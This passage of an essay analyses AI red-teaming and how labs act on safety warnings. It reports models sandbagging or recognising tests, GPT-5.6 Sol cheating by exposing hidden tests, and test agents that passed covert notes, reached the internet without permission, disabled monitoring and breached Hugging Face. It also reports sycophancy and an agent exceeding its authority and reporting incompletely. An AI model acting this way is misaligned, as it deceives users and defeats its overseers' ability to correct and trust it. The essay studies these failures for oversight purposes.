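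The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of how people will use the model after release, but red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. If all 3,000 of their attacks fail, the model's failure rate may be far below 0.1% among ordinary users and close to 100% against a criminal with a method the team never thought of. If the 3,000 trials were rewordings of a single trick, the team has learned little more than that this trick doesn't work.

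A low failure rate in single attempts can mislead too, because attackers can try again. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported a 1.4% chance that one attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would succeed about half the time within 50 tries. Real attempts are not independent, since some methods almost always work and others never do, and the company may ban the attacker first. Still, the tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. (Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan.)

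### Too little time, the wrong version, too little effort

People involved in OpenAI's hurried testing of o3 complained that the tests were less thorough and lacked resources, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's appeal to automation is plausible for tests that staff already know how to run, but less convincing for attacks that nobody has invented yet. If Heron's red team had had two days to attack the new filter instead of three, the advisers would have received a clean result for a filter that didn't work.

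Labs can save time by testing a model before they finish training it. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints, for example. But further training can add abilities or change how the model responds, so results from a checkpoint may not hold for the model that customers receive. CSET describes a red-team result as a snapshot, since the result can change with the model, its safeguards or the testers. A lab that tests early therefore needs to repeat its most important tests on the final version.

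Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little computing power. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when its harness condensed earlier parts of the session to keep the relevant information available. In AISI's exercises, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Testing only at the lower budget would have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do.

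Success rates can also understate danger because an attacker may not mind failing 19 times out of 20 if each attempt is cheap. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

Faulty tests can make scores too high or too low. Scores rise if the answers appeared in the model's training data, and fall if a task is missing a file that the model needs. Someone has to check for these faults by reading samples of what the model did.

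### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Reviewers worry most about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, for example to avoid restrictions on its release. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause some of its knowledge to be removed. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The correct answers are reassuring, but because the model often suspected a test, they are weaker evidence of how it would behave when it didn't.

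Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the behaviour of six OpenAI models in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across while working. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test, according to Infobae.

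The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain this. Those that correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately and tested only six models.

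An informal experiment on Anthropic's models points to the more familiar danger that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, given a task with a tempting way to cheat, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covered a single environment. It doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line both announced a test and hinted at what the test measured.

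More capable models are better at spotting inconsistent responses from simulated tools and obstacles that look planted, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' recognition of tests rose from almost none to near the American level within months. A lab that reuses last year's tests unchanged may therefore be measuring something different this year.

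### Cheating on tests: GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can spoil a measurement even when a model is trying its hardest. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade as cheating. On one task, Sol packed code into its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same harness.

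The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Estimate is beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to finish the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it never showed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

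METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the following month, rated Sol below the lower High threshold as well. METR's conclusion is consistent with that rating but doesn't confirm it, because a model can be well short of Critical and still be High.

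Human review can sometimes correct an estimate inflated by cheating. When METR tested the earlier GPT-5.4, it first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours, then lowered that to about six after reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating. For Sol, cheating affected too much of the evidence for a similar correction to settle the estimate.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misconduct, OpenAI would probably have noticed more dangerous tendencies too. But METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By November 2026, Gray Swan's tracker listed a cheating rate of only 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. That may be a real improvement, but a pre-release test cannot rule out that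 the model has learned to avoid detection, which is why METR wants evaluators to have deep access to a lab's internal systems.

### The charge that red-teaming is for show

Because red-team exercises can produce misleading results in so many ways, a company could easily design one to get a reassuring result. It could choose a narrow threat model, give its testers a few days, and truthfully say that it had red-teamed the product. Majumdar and colleagues note that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging such exercises, which has led to concern that some are more for show than for protection. CSET adds that people often take a promise to "red-team this AI model for safety" to mean that the model will be safe afterwards, when the exercise can only attempt to measure its safety.

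Red-teaming can be useful without providing that assurance. When testers show that a long conversation defeats Heron's refusals, the builders learn of a specific fault they can work on. Despite their criticism, Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it where necessary and check that the fix hasn't created a new problem. The lab can then add the attack to its fixed tests to catch the fault if it returns in a later model.

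How much this improves safety depends on whether a fix works beyond the attack that prompted it. Wang and colleagues argue that developers can quickly patch many single-message tricks, but models trained to resist them remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages. A lab could close hundreds of reports with such patches and leave the underlying weakness in place, so the number of faults fixed is poor evidence of safety, though each fix may be worthwhile.

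The charge is therefore strongest against a lab that cites testing alone as a reason to trust its model, and much weaker against one that can show the original failure, the change it made in response, and the result of a new attack on the repaired system. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of lab they are looking at, because most red-teaming reports rely on summary scores. CSET acknowledges that companies have security reasons for withholding details of how they test for weaknesses.

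## When critique changes a release and when it does not

A tester's finding changes a release only if someone with authority acts on it. Suppose an engineer at the lab that built Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, sees the model search for a password that nobody gave it. She has to recognise that this matters and write it down, and someone has to pass her note to the lab's advisers, who weigh it against what else they know about the model. Even if they agree with her, the lab still has to change the model, its safeguards or its release plan.

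The warning can fail to change the release at any step. The engineer may mention the password only to a colleague over lunch. Her manager may file it as an ordinary bug. The advisers may decide that it matters little given the excellent test scores. The leaders may agree with her and still launch on schedule. These outcomes look much the same to the engineer, but the lab would need a different remedy for each.

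Four cases from 2025 and 2026, three involving OpenAI and one involving Anthropic, show what happened to real warnings. Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves.

### GPT-4o: testers' unease against good numbers

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

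The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and experienced colleagues talked to it, which was known informally as a "vibe check". Other staff ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also had tests for problems such as hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

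The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the company's deployment tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

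OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It launched the update and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The good results were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which were also one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on that measure whether or not its answers were good for them. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Only the testers doing vibe checks noticed the problem, because they judged the model by a different standard.

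The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is fair, but the testers' comment that the model seemed "slightly off" did not tell decision-makers what to look for or how serious the problem might be. OpenAI could have investigated the comment for a few days, which would have been far less disruptive than cancelling the update. Once the model was public, OpenAI's staff needed only about two days of monitoring to see that something was wrong.

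They changed the model's system prompt late that Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment checks, planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions.

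The first of these promises matters most because it gave complaints about a model's behaviour some formal standing. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a tester's impression would have to be or who would judge it, so a manager who wanted to launch could still dismiss the next complaint as too vague.

### The Hugging Face breach: warnings that did not reach the right people

The GPT-4o testers' unease at least reached the people making the decision. A year later, OpenAI staff saw several signs that test agents were misbehaving, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not learn what the signs meant. Some of those agents broke into Hugging Face weeks after staff saw the signs.

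Around May 26, 2026, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes inside OpenAI's research systems. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found agents using a message board there too, but on-call staff advised against stopping the run.

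After the server crash of July 4, investigators found evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of the failed system. OpenAI took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened its controls. But the leaders of incident detection and response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 11 agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

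Staff had therefore recorded the important facts, but not in a way that led anyone senior to connect them. By July 6, about six weeks had passed since the first sighting of the message board and nine days since the second. The July responders appear to have treated the incident mainly as a security fault. They closed the weaknesses they had found in the server, which was a reasonable response to an intruder. But the agents' habit of cooperating without permission was a fault in the models, and fixing the server did not correct it. When the tests restarted, agents found another way to leave each other messages.

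The decision on June 27 is easier to understand given that the agents were taking a hacking test, which is partly meant to produce hostile-looking network activity. If staff stopped a run at every such alert, they would complete few tests. The message board should have stood out because no one had designed it as part of the exercise, but its importance is clearer now than it would have been to someone on call that day. OpenAI says only that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

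Waiting also did a kind of harm that it would not do with a fault in finished software, because a model still in training may go on learning the behaviour that prompted the warning. The research model that carried out most of the attack had trained while agents had a message board and unintended internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI rewarded models in some training runs for completing tasks by unintended methods, which can strengthen the habit of using them.

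OpenAI was also slow to recognise the breach. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19, and linked it to the breach on July 20. OpenAI has since begun to centralise its incident response so that alerts about security and model behaviour are more likely to reach the same people.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls OpenAI a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any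 profits from the allegedly risky ones.

Bonta's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

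OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the breach the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

Some OpenAI employees had seen agents reach the internet without permission more than six weeks before the breach, which supports the claim that the company could have foreseen trouble. The company's leaders did not know about the message board, and this is evidence against their having knowingly accepted this particular danger. But it does little to rebut the charge of poor oversight, since with good oversight someone would have told them.

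A lawsuit like this could also affect what staff at other labs write down. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should keep fewer records of employees' worries. But silence is also legally risky, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency and says it has not answered his office's detailed questions. The danger for safety reviewers is that colleagues start raising concerns only in conversation, where they are easiest to lose.

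### GPT-6.1 Astra: a favourable result that did not prevail

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and what the user had authorised. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

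An agent asked to tidy one folder might exceed its authority by deleting files in another because they seem to be duplicates. If it then reports only that it tidied the first folder, the user has no reason to check the other one. Exceeding authority and reporting incompletely are therefore worse together than either would be alone.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persistent on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", or giving up too easily, than earlier models. Users would probably like this improvement, but the model also had a fault that they might not notice at first. OpenAI did not launch it, although it had launched a model with a similar combination in 2025.

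The difference fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode. The faults Jain described concern how the model behaves, not the dangerous abilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, and in early 2025 such faults would not normally have blocked a launch. The reviewers' concern was also more specific than "slightly off". They named two things an agent must do and said that this one did not do them well enough.

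But OpenAI was under far more pressure in September 2026. It was still dealing with the Hugging Face breach, and days earlier it had disclosed that its agents had visited US government websites. Executives from several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI also had another product, GPT-6.1 Sol, to offer in the model's place. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same test results would have stopped the release if the company had been under less pressure or had no substitute.

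OpenAI has not made clear who made the decision. Jain explained it on the company's behalf, but the safety team may not have had the final say. The decision could have come from the chief executive or from the board's Safety and Security Committee. If the chief executive accepted his advisers' recommendation, the case shows that reviewers can persuade him. If the committee stepped in after he had decided to launch, it shows that the committee can overrule him.

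In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the outcome but wanted to know more about how OpenAI had reached it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

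Barez also pointed out that if OpenAI tries again, its developers could train the model to pass the tests it failed without removing whatever caused the failures. He wants evidence that any improvement holds in situations outside those tests. A reviewer who blocks a release therefore also needs to judge the repaired model by criteria its developers have not trained it to meet.

### Anthropic's pilot report: objections in writing

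*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's model Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked two groups to criticise the report's argument in writing.

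They based this on three main claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. They then considered nine ways sabotage might begin, such as tampering with safety research, poisoning a later model's training data or stealing the model's own weights.

One set of critics, Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, had the same information as the report's writers, checked their facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team disagreed with some of the report's framings but accepted its conclusion. The team's leader explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that internal review was also a formal part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling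 Policy.

The other critic, METR, received an unredacted copy of the report and could question Anthropic's staff. It graded each objection by how much it mattered to the conclusion. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a "significant" one made a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the conclusion, and a "critical" one would probably affect it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was low.

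Two of METR's three significant objections concerned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 would probably reveal any bad intentions, because it would have to write out its reasoning to pursue them. METR replied that a model might learn during training to act on a bad goal, or to recognise a test, without writing anything about it. People who read its reasoning would then see nothing wrong, and Anthropic's tests of its behaviour would be less reliable than the company claimed. The third objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. Even a fairly limited model might manage either if the company took few precautions.

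Some of the minor objections were also substantial. For example, Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by sandbagging, because staff would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR pointed out that a scheming model might accept this to mislead researchers about the pace of progress while it waited for a better opportunity.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant. The drop is evidence that Anthropic responded, but it is not an exact count of the problems fixed, because METR added some issues along the way and raised others only in conversation or separate messages.

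METR's most useful intervention was to question one of Anthropic's answers. It had given Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, some of which concerned the model's chain of thought. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn only to stop writing them down, and reviewers can then no longer trust its reasoning as evidence. Anthropic first answered that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

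Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that there had been "internal miscommunications" about this, which became clear only because of METR's questions. The critique therefore corrected a factual error that Anthropic's staff had missed. The company was moving away from this kind of training in newer models, and says its work with METR sped up some of the changes.

The review could not affect the original release of Opus 4, because Anthropic launched the model in May 2025 and sent out the draft report for review on August 20. It published everything on October 28. Anthropic's policy did not require such a report for a model at that level, and its edits in response to the reviewers mostly clarified the existing situation instead of adding safeguards. The report lists measures the company could take, including automatic monitoring of most internal use. Anthropic estimated that this monitoring could reduce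 the risk by more than a factor of ten if the monitor could also intervene.

METR's access was also limited. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to compare their accounts, but had interviewed only one by publication. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every objection. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

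Anthropic continued the practice with its report on Claude Opus 4.6, answering more than two dozen questions from METR (2026) about specific passages. METR reviewed the February 11, 2026 version and then a revised version it received on March 3. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic would have had little reason to raise the estimate if it wrote such reports purely for reassurance.

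### Why public cases are a selected sample

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they were. The GPT-4o update reached millions of people before OpenAI withdrew it. The outside victim of the July breach disclosed it. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic chose to publish a trial of its review process on a model it already considered low-risk.

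Outsiders are therefore most likely to hear about warnings that a lab ignored with visible consequences, and about reviews that a company is happy to show. They will rarely hear about a tester who persuaded her manager to fix a fault the same afternoon, and they will miss cases in which a lab ignored a sound warning and was lucky. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's board committee mentioned two requests for delay without explaining them, which gives some idea of how much outsiders don't see.

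The public record also leaves out most false alarms, which makes it hard to judge what a lab should have done. Suppose testers feel vaguely uneasy about ten of a company's next hundred updates, and two of those ten would harm users. If the company launches all ten, the public will learn about the two failures and conclude that it should have listened to the testers. Holding back all ten would prevent both failures but delay eight sound updates. One warning that proved at least partly false, about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is public. The week of tests it prompted was arguably worthwhile, but nobody can work out how often such warnings are right from the handful of cases that reached the press.

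The companies have described specific failures in some detail, so these cases can still show how a warning fails, but not how often labs fail or whether Anthropic handles criticism better than OpenAI.

### What separates effective critique from token critique

Effective challenge is critique by informed, objective people with the standing to change the outcome. Token critique may involve the same people and produce the same documents, but the outcome doesn't depend on it. The table shows how a lab might handle the warning about Heron's password searches under effective challenge and under token critique.

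| Feature | Token handling | Effective handling |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Advisers hear about the searches after the lab has announced a launch date | Advisers hear about them before employees start using Heron for real work |
| Specificity | "Heron sometimes oversteps" | Heron searched for passwords in 14 of 200 tasks it could not finish; the logs are attached |
| Named owner | "The team will look into it" | One manager has to resolve it by a set date |
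| Written answer | The minutes record that advisers "noted" the finding | The manager records the fix, the result of a new test and the reason for accepting any remaining risk |
| Power to block | Heron's use expands on schedule, whatever the answer | Heron stays with a small group until the advisers accept the answer |

Early criticism is easier to act on. In May 2026, OpenAI could have stopped a few research runs with little effect on its customers. When testers tried the GPT-4o update, by contrast, the company already had a finished product and encouraging results from real users. But early signs are also harder to interpret, as the June 27 alert shows, so a lab that wants to benefit from early warnings has to investigate some that turn out not to matter. Late criticism can still matter, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after building it. It can also influence later decisions. METR's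 questions came too late to stop the launch of Opus 4, but they reached Anthropic in time to influence how it trained later models, so judging the review only by that launch would understate its effect.

A lab can check a specific objection. When METR asked how much pressure Anthropic's training had put on the model's reasoning, the company could investigate. The GPT-4o testers offered only an impression that the model was "slightly off". Labs should still take vague complaints seriously, because experienced testers often notice a problem before they can describe it. A lab could require specific evidence for a long delay but let a vague complaint trigger a short investigation. The lab would then be responsible for turning the complaint into a testable claim.

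A warning can pass through several competent teams without being resolved if it has no named owner. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, one group saw the message board, another traced an alert to it, and others repaired the server. Each seems to have dealt only with its own part of the problem. Someone responsible for the agents' behaviour as a whole might have asked why the same improvised message board kept turning up. That person would also have needed the authority to see reports from all of these teams.

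Requiring a written answer makes it harder to dismiss a critic with a general assurance. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was wrong, but it was definite and on the record, so METR could question it and the company could correct it. The requirement can become a formality if staff learn to send the same few sentences each time. It works better when the critic can reply, as METR did, and when others can read the exchange. Staff can still disagree with the critic. Bowman and colleagues rejected some objections to their report, and publishing the reviews beside it let readers judge the dispute.

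The power to block a release changes how people treat the other steps in a review. If a launch cannot proceed until a reviewer is satisfied, its managers have a reason to bring her evidence early and answer her questions properly. Without that requirement, they may still do so out of conscience or professional pride, but they can also launch without doing so if they run out of time. OpenAI's decision to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch mattered for this reason, even though the company's leaders, not the testers, still held the authority to block.

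The power to halt a run is of little use to someone who does not see the danger. On June 27, the on-call staff could have recommended stopping the test, but they advised that it could continue. An absolute right to halt any run would not have changed the result that day unless the lab had also taught them that agents passing notes to one another was a reason to use it.

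## What makes reviewers independent

A reviewer who recognises a danger may still keep quiet if she could lose a promotion or her job for reporting it. She is independent to the extent that she can reach an unwelcome conclusion and report it without fearing the people who wanted a different one. No employee is fully independent of the company that pays her, so it is more useful to check each part of independence separately.

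### The parts of independence

The woman who leads the red team for Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, has a reason to go easy on it if the person who chose her and decides her pay is also responsible for launching it. The lab can have someone else set her salary, but shares are harder to deal with, because a reviewer who owns some gains from a successful launch whoever her manager is. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

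A reviewer's reporting line matters because whoever reads a finding first can ask her to soften it. The organisation chart shows where her reports are supposed to go. Comparing her drafts with the versions that advisers received would show whether anyone changed them on the way.

A reviewer also needs to see the evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information she might need into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (staff interviews and incident records) and technical (test results, logs and code). She could learn from OpenAI's policies how the company meant to handle alerts before the Hugging Face breach, but she would need the incident records to learn that staff had let the test continue on June 27.

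A reviewer who designed a filter is judging her own work when she tests it by attacking it. Whether reviewers worked on the design is one of the easier parts of independence to check, since the lab can compare the names on the design with the names on the review.

A reviewer's independence also depends on who can remove her. A company can get rid of a troublesome reviewer without firing her, by reassigning her or cutting her budget. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of Preparedness, to a job focused on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI said he would still work on core AI safety, and there is no public evidence that he had reported anything unwelcome. But if the company had needed the board's consent to move him, someone outside management would have heard the reasons.

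Finally, a reviewer may need to reach the board without going through the chief executive. This helps only if the directors are independent too. Not For Private Gain points out that two recent additions to OpenAI's boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are prominent customers of the company. The coalition thinks this may create conflicts of interest.

### Effective challenge, as bank supervisors defined it

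Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the people who build a model are rarely its harshest critics. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks for "effective challenge" in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. They wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

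A reviewer at a bank has a stronger incentive to find faults if she works separately from the developers and if the bank's pay and culture reward her for finding them. She needs enough technical skill to understand what she is reviewing. Her influence comes from formal authority, her standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers.

Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off were competent enough to notice the fault, but had too little influence to delay the launch. The OpenAI staff who linked suspicious agent activity to a test on June 27 could have recommended stopping it, but they apparently did not recognise the danger and advised that stopping it was not required.

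The supervisors valued independence because it improves a critic's incentives, but they did not require it for every task. Developers could do some of the checking themselves, provided that someone independent then reviewed their work critically. A lab could apply the same rule to Heron. The builders, who know the model best, would run the standard tests, and the red team would examine how they ran them.

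The banking agencies appear to have replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised version in April 2026. AI labs were never subject to the guidance. More importantly, bank examiners can inspect a bank's records and question its staff about how a challenge went. AI labs in the United States have no equivalent examiner, so a lab's claim to practise effective challenge rests on its own assessment.

### Three places to put a reviewer

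A lab can place reviewers inside the team that builds a product. These reviewers hear about faults the day they appear and can often get them fixed without a meeting. But they work to the team's launch date and report to the manager who has to meet it.

A lab can create a separate safety team with its own head. The team's members can compare several products, and no product manager decides their bonuses. But they depend on the product teams to tell them what is happening, and the head of safety usually answers to an executive who also wants the launch to succeed.

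An internal audit function is more independent. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether a company's governance, risk management and controls work, and they report directly to the board. The profession dates from the 1930s, and listed companies, financial firms and public bodies now routinely use internal auditors, as Gomez and colleagues explain. A chief auditor proposes what to examine and the board approves the plan, so managers cannot exclude an awkward subject.

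According to Gomez and colleagues, audits that test a frontier lab's models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date as people invent new attacks. Audits of security controls and monitoring stay current longer. Audits of governance are the cheapest and stay current the longest. They cover who makes decisions, how staff escalate a concern and what happens when leaders override advice.

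An auditor of Heron's release would therefore mainly check whether the advisers had received the red team's full report, whether anyone had attacked the filter again after the builders changed it, and whether the leaders had written down why they went ahead. She would do little red-teaming. Her checks would require less knowledge of AI than reviewing the model does, and they could expose a token review.

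| Question | Reviewers in the product team | Separate safety team | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets their pay? | The product's manager | The head of safety | The chief auditor, under the board's oversight |
| Who reads their findings first? | The product's manager | The head of safety | The board and senior management |
| What do they see? | Daily work, including problems nobody has written down | Test results and whatever the builders share | In principle, any record they ask for |
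| Did they help build the model? | Often | Sometimes, if they designed its safeguards | No |
| Who can remove them? | The product's manager | The head of safety or the chief executive | The board, in the case of the chief auditor |
| What is most likely to go wrong? | They adopt the team's assumptions and deadlines | They hear about a problem late | They arrive after the decision or miss a technical fault |

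These arrangements are typical, but a lab could vary them. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed form of internal audit, in which a chief auditor employed by the company brings in outside specialists. The lab can then share its most sensitive information only with the chief auditor and still gain some outside credibility.

Internal audit would fit a frontier lab awkwardly in some ways. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. They also cite Schuett, who doubted that auditors could easily stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. As of December 2025, they found little evidence that labs had anyone checking their governance as a whole. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nudges companies toward such checks. Signatories must make someone responsible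 for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the board or its equivalent, but the company can still choose the assessor.

### Closeness brings knowledge, distance brings candour

An engineer who sees the model Heron search for a password will probably tell a reviewer at the next desk before she tells an auditor, because she knows the reviewer and can easily mention it. But the reviewer has to keep working with the same people, and may drop the matter if they say it is a harmless bug. An auditor would not have that difficulty, but she can't record the incident if nobody tells her about it.

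Outside reviewers can also catch mistakes that insiders share. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, its questions exposed an error that the company's own stress-testing team had missed. This suggests that people at the same company can fail to question the same assumption, though one case cannot show that outsiders are generally better at finding mistakes.

A lab can get some of the advantages of both closeness and distance by seating a reviewer with the product team while the head of safety sets her pay and decides her next job. But engineers may stop confiding in her once they think of her as an informer. Rotating reviewers between teams keeps them from becoming too attached to one product, but each move wastes some of what they have learned. A lab has more to gain from closeness early in training, when signs of trouble are faint and mostly unrecorded, and more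 from distance just before a release, when the model is finished and has a launch date.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

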